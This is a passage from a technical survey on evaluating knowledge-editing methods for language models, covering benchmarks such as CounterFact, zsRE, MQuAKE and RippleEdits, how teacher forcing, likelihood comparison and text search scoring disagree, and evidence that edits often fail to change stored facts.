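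They measured locality by how much accuracy fell on other questions, chosen without regard to the edit. With an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points for all four editing methods they compared. They suggest that the edits may have given the model extra practice at answering questions, which could have hidden some damage.

One of their examples shows another way a test can miss damage from an edit. After they edited a model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, it also named him as vice-president. A randomly chosen question would probably not concern Mexican politics. Even a question about the vice-president would not have changed the model's accuracy, because its answer before the edit was also wrong.

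### Why CounterFact uses false targets

Both De Cao and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues chose zsRE edit targets from answers that a model already rated highly. De Cao and colleagues had BART list its most probable answers to each question and used all but the first as targets. An edit then only had to move a likely answer up a few places in the model's ranking. In 2021, Peter Hase and colleagues pointed out that such tests make editing look easier than it is.

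True targets cause a similar problem. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a version of zsRE in which the edit target is the correct answer. In one record, the question is what year the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, entered service, and the target is 1958. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL scored 22.2 per cent on the edit questions and 21.3 per cent on their rewordings. An edited model that answers a rewording correctly may therefore have learned the fact from its original training text, not from the edit.

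The 22.2 per cent overstates how often GPT-2 XL could already answer, because zsRE's usual scoring gives credit for individual tokens. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, found that the unedited model scored 23.9 per cent on their sample by that method, but only 4.9 per cent when it had to write an answer containing the expected text. Still, it is easier to make an answer the model's top prediction when its tokens are already probable.

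Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 edits that each replace the true object of a fact with a false one. For example, one edit changes the location of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The training text is very unlikely to contain this claim, so if the model puts the university in Glasgow in answer to a reworded question, the edit is the most plausible reason.

Even when the edit target is false, a model may already give it a higher probability than the true object before the edit. This happened in 22.2 per cent of CounterFact records for GPT-2 XL and 16.3 per cent for GPT-J, a larger model with 6 billion parameters. In these cases the model may never have learned the original fact, so the test still needs a measurement before the edit.

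Unlike most corrections and updates, a CounterFact edit contradicts much of what the model has learned about the subject. A model edited to place Gazi University in Glasgow will still have learned many facts that connect the university with Turkey. This makes CounterFact a good test of whether an edit can override an existing answer, but a less direct test of how well a method handles ordinary updates.

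Meng and colleagues also changed the test of locality. In their version of zsRE, each record has one question unrelated to the edited fact, such as when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2 per cent on these questions before editing and between 23.2 and 24.9 per cent after editing with any of seven methods. Meng and colleagues suspected that the questions were too far from the edited facts to reveal any harm from the edits.

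CounterFact tests edited models on "neighbouring" subjects, for which the original object is true. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, the model should still locate places such as the Louvre in Paris. Zhu and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that one way of changing Charles Darwin's birthplace to France would tend to move Shakespeare's there too.

On these neighbours, the unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the true object 78.1 per cent of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, this fell to 40.4 per cent, although the same method had lowered the score on zsRE's unrelated questions by only one point. The two collections score answers differently, so the sizes of the losses aren't comparable. But a fall of nearly 38 points is clear evidence of damage that didn't show up on the zsRE questions.

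### One record and its prompts

Pohl and colleagues print part of the CounterFact record for the composer Leonardo Balada. The edit changes the city where he worked from Pittsburgh to Paris.

| What the prompt tests | Prompt | Wanted answer | Other names for the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | "Leonardo Balada found employment in ___" | Paris | success rate, reliability, efficacy |
| Generalisation | "Leonardo Balada worked in ___", after an unrelated sentence | Paris | equivalence accuracy, generality, paraphrase score |
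| Locality | "Carlo Rovelli was employed in ___" | Pittsburgh | retain accuracy, specificity, neighbourhood score |

Edit success is the share of edit prompts for which the edited model gives the edit target. Generalisation is the same share for reworded prompts. Locality is the share of prompts about unedited facts for which the answer stays the same. Papers differ in what counts as giving an answer. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues only check which of the two objects, here Paris or Pittsburgh, has the higher probability.

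The unrelated sentence before the reworded prompt is about an army training camp near a place called Asahan. The edited model therefore has to handle a distracting context as well as a new wording. If it fails, we can't tell from this one prompt which of the two was the cause.

The record includes the physicist Carlo Rovelli because he also worked in Pittsburgh. If the edited model places him in Paris, the edit has changed more than it should. Another prompt is about where Salvador Dalí used to work. The recorded answer for him was already "Paris", so it should remain correct after the edit.

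A full record has two reworded prompts and ten prompts about neighbours. It also has prompts for free generation, in which the model continues a text in its own words. One of these for Gazi University begins "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating". The continuation doesn't have to name the city, but it should fit Glasgow if the edit has worked.

A program compares the generated text with Wikipedia articles about other subjects that really have the new property, such as organisations based in Glasgow. The more closely the vocabulary matches, the higher the consistency score. A separate fluency score falls when the text becomes repetitive.

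Free text can reveal errors that the short prompts miss. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, one version of GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond, which fits the new location. A version edited by another method also placed it in Scotland, but described a "campus" with the University of Edinburgh's medical school on it instead of an island. Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift" and say that it is hard to measure automatically.

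The automatic fluency score also doesn't capture every difference that readers notice. Fifteen volunteers compared texts that GPT-2 XL had written after 50 different edits. They found the text somewhat less fluent after ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced, than after fine-tuning with a limit on parameter changes. The automatic scores were almost identical, at 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for fine-tuning.

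### What comes from LAMA

CounterFact builds on ParaRel, Elazar and colleagues' collection of reworded templates, which itself builds on LAMA, and it keeps LAMA's design of triples and templates. For each record, Meng and colleagues took a triple from ParaRel and chose one of the relation's templates at random for the edit and two others for the rewordings. They drew the false object from the objects ParaRel lists for the relation, with common objects more likely to be chosen, much as Zhu and colleagues had done.

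This design kept some of LAMA's weaknesses. People can work in several cities, so "Paris" doesn't strictly contradict "Pittsburgh". The phrase "worked in", like LAMA's template "[X] used to work in [Y]", also doesn't make clear that the answer should be a city. Comparing only two cities avoids that problem, but an edit can then count as successful even when neither city is the model's top answer.

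The false target removes one of LAMA's main difficulties, which is that a model can guess the right answer from the subject's name. Nothing about the name "Leonardo Balada" suggests that the editor chose Paris. A method could still succeed by making the model favour Paris for everyone, just as some of the optimised prompts made it favour common answers, so the neighbour prompts are there to test for this.

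CounterFact checks the answers to those prompts against Wikidata, so it drops the direct comparison with the model's own earlier answers that De Cao and colleagues had introduced. Unedited GPT-2 XL scores 78.1 per cent on locality, and unedited GPT-J scores 83.0 per cent. An edited model's score should therefore be compared with the same model's score before editing, not with 100 per cent.

Researchers have also used the test on other kinds of model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) uses the first 2,000 CounterFact records to compare edits in Mamba, a newer type of language model, with edits in a GPT-style model of the same size. In 2025, Pohl and colleagues still described zsRE and CounterFact as the two main collections for measuring edit success, generalisation and locality.

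Newer collections add questions about the consequences of an edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) also uses stricter criteria. It counts only edits that succeeded and only test questions that the model answered correctly beforehand, so any wrong answer after the edit is new.

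## Do different ways of scoring an edit agree?

Common ways of scoring an edit can give very different results for the same edited model. A model may assign the edit target a higher probability than the old answer, yet give a third answer when asked the question. It may also predict most of the target's tokens when the test supplies the correct preceding tokens, but write something else when it generates the answer on its own. Two studies from 2025 scored the same edits by several rules. In one, an editing method could move from first place to last when the rule changed. In the other, average edit success fell from about 96 per cent to between 39 and 56 per cent under more realistic conditions.

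### Three scoring rules

In the formulas below, $x$ is the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the tokens of the edit target $y$, and $p$ is the edited model's probability for a token.

The usual rule for zsRE checks the target one token at a time. The tester gives the model the prompt and looks at its most probable next token. Whether or not that token is right, the tester then adds the target's true first token to the prompt and looks at the prediction for the second, and so on. This practice of feeding the model the correct earlier tokens instead of its own has the name teacher forcing. The score is the share of tokens that match:

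$$\text{token accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\underset{v}{\arg\max}\; p(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = y_t\right]$$

If the target is a single token, this is top-answer accuracy without LAMA's restricted vocabulary.

CounterFact's rule compares the edit target with the old object $o$. The edit passes if

$$P(y \mid x) > P(o \mid x), \qquad \text{where} \quad P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

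No other answer affects the result. Papers differ in how they treat answer length. Pohl and colleagues compare the probabilities of the whole answers, while *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the average log-probability per token. With the invented probabilities in the BEAR example, an edit from Florence to Ravenna would fail under the first method but pass under the second.

The remaining rule lets the model write. It generates a fixed number of tokens, each based on its own earlier ones, and a program searches the text for the target. If $A$ is the set of accepted names for the target and $g_n(x)$ is the text after $n$ tokens, the answer passes if

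$$\text{some } a \in A \text{ occurs in } g_n(x)$$

Two newer collections use this rule. MQuAKE tests whether a model draws conclusions from an edit. For example, if an editor replaces Rishi Sunak with Keir Starmer as British prime minister, the model should also name a different person as the prime minister's spouse. RippleEdits, the 2023 collection of questions about an edit's consequences, also covers facts that the edit should not have changed.

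Suppose an editor changes Dante's birthplace from Florence to Ravenna, and the edited model then gives the following probabilities. For simplicity, each name is one token.

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rome | 0.30 |
| Ravenna (edit target) | 0.02 |
| Florence (old answer) | 0.01 |

The edit passes the likelihood comparison because 0.02 is more than 0.01. Its token accuracy is zero because Rome is the most probable answer. If the model generates text by always picking the most probable token, it writes that Dante was born in Rome. The search for "Ravenna" then passes only if the word appears later in the text, perhaps in a sentence about where Dante died.

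Longer targets cause a different disagreement. One edit in a 2025 collection concerns the husband of the photographer Grete Stern, and its target is "Horacio Coppola", which a tokeniser might split into four tokens.

| Text the model receives | Its prediction | Target token |
|---|---|---|
| the question | Walter | Hor |
| the question, then "Hor" | acio | acio |
| the question, then "Horacio" | Cop | Cop |
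| the question, then "Horacio Cop" | pola | pola |

Three of the four tokens match, so the score is 0.75, but on its own the model would begin with "Walter" and name a different man. The last three tokens were easy to predict once the tester had supplied the beginning of the name.

A score of 1 is far more informative than a partial one. If every token matches under teacher forcing, the tester never had to correct the model, so the model would have written the same tokens on its own from the same prompt, as long as it always picked the most probable token. Teacher forcing therefore inflates only partial scores. Even a perfect score, though, doesn't show what the model would write after the end of the target.

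### How the rule changes the ranking

Pohl and colleagues tested four ways of editing GPT-J and GPT-2 XL:

- MEMIT, a successor to ROME, calculates changes to the parameters of several layers and can insert many facts at once.
- LoRA trains a small set of added parameters on the new facts.
- The in-context editor leaves the model alone and puts sentences stating the new facts before every prompt.
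- The context-retriever does the same with only the four stored facts that a search program finds closest to the prompt.

They drew 2,048 examples from each of four collections, made 16 edits at a time, and let the models write 20 tokens for the text search. The table gives GPT-J's results as percentages.

| Collection and rule | Context-retriever | In-context | MEMIT | LoRA | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
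| zsRE, token accuracy | 73.5 | 76.4 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 27.8 |
| zsRE, text search | 61.9 | 65.6 | 62.9 | 65.3 | 6.6 |
| CounterFact, token accuracy | 36.5 | 39.1 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 9.5 |
| CounterFact, likelihood comparison | 80.0 | 79.4 | 86.6 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| CounterFact, text search | 50.5 | 51.1 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| MQuAKE, token accuracy | 33.0 | 34.5 | 21.1 | 30.0 | 20.4 |
| MQuAKE, text search | 21.3 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 13.3 | 5.0 |
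| RippleEdits, token accuracy | 62.1 | 62.6 | 50.2 | 59.1 | 35.3 |
| RippleEdits, text search | 50.0 | 47.8 | 47.5 | 53.7 | 54.3 |

On CounterFact, MEMIT beats the other three editors by more than six points when the test compares likelihoods, but it scores lowest of the four by token accuracy. The same reversal occurs with GPT-2 XL, where MEMIT is first by likelihood comparison (77.9 per cent) and last by token accuracy (20.5 per cent). Pohl and colleagues write that MEMIT also scores lowest by text search, but in their tables LoRA scores slightly lower for both models.

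The paper doesn't explain why likelihood comparison favours MEMIT. One possible reason is that the scores seem to combine prompts about edited facts with prompts about neighbours, whose answers should stay the same. The unedited GPT-J scores 61.4 per cent by likelihood comparison, which it could hardly do on the edited facts alone. By token accuracy it scores only 9.5 per cent, so few neighbour prompts can pass whatever the editing method, and the score depends mostly on the edited facts. Likelihood comparison gives the neighbours much more influence, so a method that leaves them undisturbed can score well even if the edited model often doesn't rank the new answers first.

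Which rule is stricter also depends on the collection. All four editors score higher by token accuracy than by text search on zsRE, but lower on CounterFact. The length of the targets probably explains much of this. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) found that 77.1 per cent of the targets in a sample of 3,000 zsRE edits had more than one token with newer models' tokenisers, compared with 1.3 per cent for CounterFact. Token accuracy can give partial credit for a longer target, but it gives none for a one-token target unless that token comes first. Text search counts the target if it appears anywhere in the model's 20 tokens of output.

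On RippleEdits, whether editing improves the score depends on the scoring rule. Every editor scores at least 14 points higher than the unedited GPT-J by token accuracy, but none scores higher by text search. The unedited GPT-2 XL also has the highest text-search score, at 56.2 per cent. Part of the reason is that some questions cover facts the model had already learned, and by design an unedited model answers all of those correctly.

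MEMIT's result on MQuAKE is also hard to interpret from one score. Its token accuracy is 21.1 per cent, barely above the unedited GPT-J's 20.4, but text search finds the target three times as often after the edit. The ranking of the two editors that add sentences to the prompt also depends on the score. For GPT-2 XL, the in-context editor leads the context-retriever by 1.6 points in token accuracy but trails it by 11.7 points in text search.

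The results also depend on how many edits are made at once. Pohl and colleagues repeated the tests with between 1 and 2,048 simultaneous edits. The in-context editor's scores on zsRE and CounterFact dropped sharply above 64 edits, because the sentences exceeded the amount of text the model can process at once. MEMIT's scores fell less as the number of edits grew. LoRA did much worse with most batches larger than 16, the size for which Pohl and colleagues had tuned its settings. A ranking at 16 edits therefore partly reflects that tuning.

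### False matches in generated text

Searching the generated text comes closest to how people use a model, but a match doesn't always mean the model answered the question. Pohl and colleagues had people read up to 64 tokens of generated text for each of 200 test prompts and judge whether the model's first answer was correct.

For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in ___", the accepted answer was "Rome". The model wrote about the Italian Parliament and De Gasperi's time as prime minister, then added that he was born in Rome. The program counted this as correct because of the birthplace. Another prompt asked for the main mineral in lithium batteries. The model answered "Lithium" at once, but the program accepted only lower-case "lithium", so the answer passed because of a later sentence about the electrolyte. A shorter text without that sentence would have failed.

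Missed correct answers were fairly rare once the text had at least 10 tokens. False matches became more common beyond 30 tokens, since a longer text mentions more names. These false matches also seem to explain why the context-retriever gained on the in-context editor as the text grew longer. Pohl and colleagues chose 150 of the 200 prompts because at least one editor produced its first match in the second half of the text, so the raw count of errors in this sample exaggerates how often the search goes wrong in general.

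The alternative is to have another language model judge the answers. Pohl and colleagues tested two models as judges on the same prompts, with texts of 24 tokens. Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the human raters on 89.7 to 95.5 per cent of the answers, depending on the collection, which was slightly more than the text search, at 88.2 to 91.7 per cent. Mistral 7B agreed with them on only 62.5 to 75.7 per cent.

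### Taking away the target's tokens and length

Teacher forcing gives the model part of the answer. It also reveals the answer's length, because the test ends with the target's last token. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these two kinds of help raise the scores.

The researchers built QAEdit, a collection of 19,249 questions from Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Its edit targets are the true answers, unlike CounterFact's, which are false. The researchers used only questions that the model got wrong before the edit. They tested six editing methods on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

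Each edit received two scores. The usual test gives the model the bare question and measures token accuracy under teacher forcing. The more realistic test puts task instructions before the question and lets the model write until it stops on its own. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judges whether the answer is correct. The table shows the average percentages across all methods and models.

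| Collection | Edit success, usual test | Edit success, realistic test | Generalisation, usual test | Generalisation, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

The scores also fall steeply on the two older collections, so QAEdit's questions can't be the main cause. The methods also rank differently in the two tests. For Llama 3 8B on QAEdit, GRACE, which stores edits in a separate lookup table, fell from second in the usual test (99.9 per cent) to last in the realistic one (1.8 per cent). ROME rose from third to first, although its score fell from 98.7 to 69.1 per cent.

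To find the causes, Yang and colleagues changed one condition at a time in tests of Llama 3 8B on 3,000 QAEdit questions. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE stores its edits in a separate copy of one part of the model. All figures are edit success rates in per cent.

| Conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Question alone* | | | | | |
| Teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
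| Model's own tokens, cut to the target's length | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
| The same, but a judge decides | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
| The same, but not cut | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
| *Instructions before the question* | | | | | |
| Teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Model's own tokens, cut to the target's length | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
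| The same, but a judge decides | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| The same, but not cut | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

With the question alone, removing teacher forcing lowers scores by an average of only 4 points, as expected when nearly every token was already right. With instructions, more of the edits are unreliable, and removing it lowers scores by 19 points. GRACE's score falls the most, from 41.2 to 3.6 per cent, evidently because many of its partial matches depended on the tokens that the tester had supplied.

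Cutting answers to the target's length has an even larger effect. Without it, average edit success falls by 61 points when the prompt is the question alone and by 20 points when it includes instructions. The judge accepted all of FT-M's answers when the program cut them to the target's length, but only 20.2 per cent when it didn't. So about 80 per cent of the answers must have begun correctly but lost credit for what came next.

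Yang and colleagues give examples of such continuations. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and kept repeating the name. When the target was "April 1st", the model wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Both answers would pass a text search for the target. The second is nonsense, but a reader would still learn who won the prize from the first.

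The realistic score therefore combines two problems, a missing fact and an inability to finish an answer. The instructions seem to help with the second, since they raised FT-M's score for uncut answers from 20.2 to 52.8 per cent. Both problems count as failures in a product, but a study of whether the edit changed the model's answer would do better to report them separately.

When a model is edited many times, many of the edits fail even under generous scoring. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits to the same model one after another, then tested all the edits. Average edit success was 37 to 49 per cent in the usual test, depending on the model, and 7 to 12 per cent in the realistic one. FT-M did best by far, scoring 97.3 per cent in the usual test and 53.1 per cent in the realistic one on Llama 2 7B.

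### Which rules are still in use

Papers from 2026 still rely heavily on the older rules, though some add stricter ones. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, use token accuracy under teacher forcing both to report results and to choose which layer of a model to edit. They describe edit success above 95 per cent as "typically sufficient for practical deployment". Editing the best layer of Llama 2 7B with a revised version of ROME gave them a score of 96.7 per cent on zsRE. Yang and colleagues had used the same version of ROME on the chat version of that model and scored 96.4 per cent, but only 74.1 per cent in the realistic test. A method can therefore score above 95 per cent even though about a quarter of its edits fail in the realistic test.

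*KLOD* (Jeong and colleagues, August 2026) also uses token accuracy for its main results. It cites Yang and colleagues' objection and includes results without teacher forcing in an appendix.

In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) let the model continue from its own tokens, but they still cut its output to the target's length and give credit for each matching position. This corresponds to the second row of Yang and colleagues' experiment, where GRACE still scored 99.6 per cent. In *HoReN*, GRACE has 99 per cent edit success after 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B. Matching by position can also be too strict. If the model wrote "the photographer Horacio Coppola", every token of the name would be in the wrong place and the answer could score zero.

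When the target is several sentences long, Fang and colleagues measure how closely the answer resembles it. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore uses a language model to compare meaning. These measures can disagree too. After ten edits to Llama 3.1 8B, an older method called UnKE scored higher than HoReN on the original questions by BLEU (0.191 to 0.143), but HoReN scored higher by the simplest version of ROUGE (0.583 to 0.453) and by BERTScore.

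*Moir* reports scores under two rules for the same edits. The scores below, in per cent, are for OLMo 2 7B after MEMIT had made 2,000 CounterFact edits to it.

| Prompt | Likelihood comparison | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the edit | 96.1 | 83.0 |
| Reworded | 83.1 | 44.3 |

Nearly all CounterFact targets are single tokens, so partial credit can't explain much of the difference. For about 39 per cent of the reworded prompts, the edited model must have given the new object a higher probability than the old one but ranked some other token first. Reporting only the likelihood comparison would make generalisation look almost twice as good.

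### Reasons to keep the older rules

The older rules take little compute. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that teacher forcing lets a model predict all the answer's tokens in a single pass. Without it, a model has to generate a 20-token answer one token at a time. The difference adds up when researchers test thousands of edits, each with several prompts, on many combinations of models and methods.

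Shared rules also make results easier to compare and reproduce. Datta et al. and Kwon et al. both give this as a reason for using EasyEdit, a software toolkit with many editing methods and a standard set of tests. The argument is weaker when researchers run all the competing methods themselves, as these teams largely do, because they could score every method by a new rule. Shared rules matter more to readers who want to compare figures across papers.

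Neither token accuracy nor likelihood comparison needs a judge model. This saves computation and avoids the judge's mistakes, which were frequent for Mistral 7B. A company may also change or withdraw a commercial judge, and then nobody can repeat the test exactly. Likelihood comparison also detects changes too small to alter the top answer, which can help a researcher study how an edit works.

Most of these advantages don't require partial credit. The same single pass can show whether every token of the target matched, and by the argument above, a model that passes would write the whole target from that prompt. Jeong and colleagues report this stricter score for the zsRE targets with more than one token. KLOD scored 99.6 per cent on both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 99.9 per cent for ordinary token accuracy, so partial credit made little difference. The stricter score still covers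 only the exact prompt used for the edit, and a model that passes could still add a false statement after the target.

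## Does a correct answer after editing show that the stored fact has changed?

If an edited model completes "Dante was born in ___" with "Ravenna" instead of "Florence", it may now store a different fact about Dante, which it can use as it uses its other facts. Or it may only have learned to produce "Ravenna" after Dante's name and a few words about birth. Neither edit success nor generalisation can distinguish these cases, because even the reworded prompts used to measure generalisation contain his name.

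Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to separate "superficial wording changes from deeper modifications". Since 2023, other researchers have found many edits that pass its tests but fail when the model has to draw a conclusion, handle a negated sentence or keep its answer when challenged. Unedited models also fail some of these tests, so an edited model's failures need to be compared with theirs.

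### What each explanation predicts

| Test after the edit | If the fact has changed | If the model has learned a response |
|---|---|---|
| "The region where Dante was born is ___" | Emilia-Romagna | still Tuscany, or "Ravenna" |
| A question about someone else, after a mention of Dante | the same answer as before | "Ravenna" becomes more likely |
| "Dante was not born in ___" | anything but Ravenna | "Ravenna" |
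| "True or false: Dante was born in Ravenna" | true | no reason to switch from "false" |
| A user disputes the answer | as stable as the model's other facts | may return to Florence |

The two explanations are extremes, and an edit may fall between them by carrying over to some uses and not to others. The middle column also holds only if the model can do these things with facts it learned in ordinary training, so each test needs the same measurement on an unedited model as a control.

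### Questions that depend on the edited fact

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether edited models can combine a new fact with old ones. For example, after editing a model to name a new prime minister, they asked it who the prime minister's spouse was. Each record is a chain of two to four Wikidata facts in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. The edits change at least one fact in the chain, which also changes the final answer.

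The researchers kept only chains whose original facts GPT-J could recall one at a time. They wrote three versions of each combined question and counted the model as correct if it answered any of them correctly. The unedited model had to give the old answers, and the edited models had to give the new ones. The table shows GPT-J's results in per cent. MEND is a method from Mitchell and colleagues that trains a second network to calculate the parameter changes.

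| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every single fact recalled | Combined questions | Combined questions, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning with limit | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The unedited GPT-J answered only 40.5 per cent of the combined questions, even though it could recall every fact they needed, so one wrong answer is weak evidence that an edit is shallow. After editing with MEMIT, the model recalled 91.3 per cent of the chains. If it combined new facts as well as old ones, it should have answered about 37 per cent of the questions (40.5 per cent of 91.3 per cent), but it answered only 7.0 per cent. The 37 per cent estimate is probably somewhat too high, because GPT-J's training text may state some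 of the old answers directly, for instance by naming the prime minister's wife, which would let the model answer without combining facts.

A second comparison, using MeLLo, avoids that problem. Zhong, Wu and colleagues designed this method to leave the model's parameters unchanged and keep the edits in a separate list. The model splits the question into steps, answers each step provisionally and checks the answer against the most relevant entry in the list. GPT-J scored 38.9 per cent when the list held one record's edits. GPT-J can therefore combine new facts at about its usual rate if it reads them as text, so much of the failure after ROME and MEMIT must come from how they insert the facts. With the edits for 3,000 records in the list, the score dropped to 14.2 per cent, partly because the search has to find the right entries.

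A smaller collection in the same paper uses real changes in Wikidata between April 2021 and April 2023. After editing with ROME or MEMIT, GPT-J recalled every edited fact but answered only 0.3 per cent of the combined questions correctly, compared with 34.3 per cent before the edits. The researchers conclude that such methods are "hard coding" the new facts. MEND is a partial exception, because the model edited with it scored 38.2 per cent on these questions when it wrote out its reasoning, not far below the unedited model's 46.8.

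When an edited model wrongly answers a question that combines the edited fact with an unedited one, the edit may not work in the new wording, it may have damaged the unedited fact, or the model may have failed to join the two. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question separately. It also separates the 240 questions in which the edited fact is the first step from the 359 in which it is the second.

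The order matters because a question that uses the edited fact second need not name its subject. "Where was the author of the *Divine Comedy* born?" doesn't contain the word "Dante", so it wouldn't trigger a response that the model had learned only for that name. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, tested both kinds of question on 120 edits about well-known subjects. Llama 2 7B, edited with ROME, gave the edit target 99 per cent of the time. It correctly answered 20 per cent of the questions that used the edited fact first and 4 per cent of those that used it second. For GPT-2 XL the figures were 96, 22 and 0 per cent. These results are what we would expect if the models had only learned a response to the name, although the paper gives no score for the unedited models.

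### Six kinds of ripple effect

RippleEdits, the collection from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, covers a wider range of consequences. In one example, an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also:

- name Prince as Carminowe's sibling
- give Carminowe's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling
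- name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince
- give the same answer for "Prince Roger Nelson"
- still name Tyka Nelson as another sibling
- leave Prince's mother unchanged.

Counting only edits that had worked, average accuracy for ROME, MEMIT and MEND ranged from 38 to 66 per cent, but it varied greatly with the kind of question. Every method scored at least 86.8 per cent when the question used another name for the subject. On logical consequences, such as the first item in the list, GPT-J edited with ROME scored 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5 per cent for popular ones, which have many more related facts.

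The last item gives some of the clearest evidence of damage. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered only 37.6 per cent of the questions about unrelated properties of the same subject. RippleEdits includes only questions that the unedited model answers correctly, so the score before editing was 100 per cent.

But editing seems to do more than add a new response alongside the old fact. The researchers read 200 wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model edited with ROME. Of these, 20.5 per cent still gave the old object, 45 per cent avoided the question with words such as "unknown", and 34.5 per cent gave another wrong object or unrelated text. An edit can thus disturb what a model has learned about a subject without replacing it with anything coherent.

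The best method in this study didn't change the model's parameters. It stated the new fact before the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points, averaged over the three parts of RippleEdits. A model can therefore get the consequences of a new fact right without any change to its stored facts. Passing these tests shows that the model can use the new information, whether that information is in its parameters or in the prompt.

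The filter left only 33 per cent of the test questions about recent facts for GPT-J and 55 per cent for GPT-3. For popular subjects, it left 76 per cent for GPT-J and 94 per cent for GPT-3. Without such a filter, a benchmark would count many wrong answers as failures of the edit even though the model never knew the relevant facts.

In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) automated the search for consequences. A program looks for regularities in facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and a language model turns them into questions. The researchers edited three sizes of GPT-2 and scored the word overlap between the models' answers and the expected ones. For GPT-2 large, fine-tuning scored 24.58 per cent on the edited facts and 0.45 per cent on the derived questions. ROME scored 10.23 and 6.08 per cent.

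These results are harder to interpret than those of MQuAKE, because even the direct scores are so low that most of the edits can't have worked. A third method, Knowledge Neurons, scored 1.34 per cent on the edited facts and 14.26 per cent on the derived questions. The model probably answered the derived questions from what it already knew, since edits that hardly took effect can't have had many consequences. One sample question, for example, asks for Carl Sagan's occupation and expects the answer "author". The researchers, however, take the scores as a sign that the method generalises well.

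### Side effects of mentioning the subject

CounterFact's locality prompts test neighbouring subjects without mentioning the edited one. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) added the edited fact before the prompt. For example, it put "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" before "The native language of Montesquieu is ___". The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model gave the true object (here French) a higher probability than the edit target (English).

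| Method | GPT-J, usual prompt | GPT-J, edited fact first | GPT-2 XL, usual prompt | GPT-2 XL, edited fact first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83 | 63 | 78 | 52 |
| Fine-tuning with limit | 79 | 54 | 71 | 38 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 | 76 | 14 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 77 | 32 |

The extra sentence lowers the unedited GPT-J's score by 20 points, much as misleading words before a prompt misled BERT. The effect of an edit is therefore the gap between the edited and unedited models when both are given the extra sentence. ROME scores 30 points below the unedited GPT-J and MEMIT 23 points below, while on the usual prompts the gaps were 4 points and 1 point. Fine-tuning did best of the three with the extra sentence, although earlier work had found it weaker on reworded prompts.

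Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call these "loud facts". In their illustration, a small GPT-2 model is edited to place the Louvre in Rome, and after a mention of the Louvre it completes "Obama was born in ___" with "Rome". An ordinary fact shouldn't affect answers about unrelated people, so this result favours the learned response. But the added sentence contains both the edited subject and the edit target, so the experiment doesn't show which of them causes the error.

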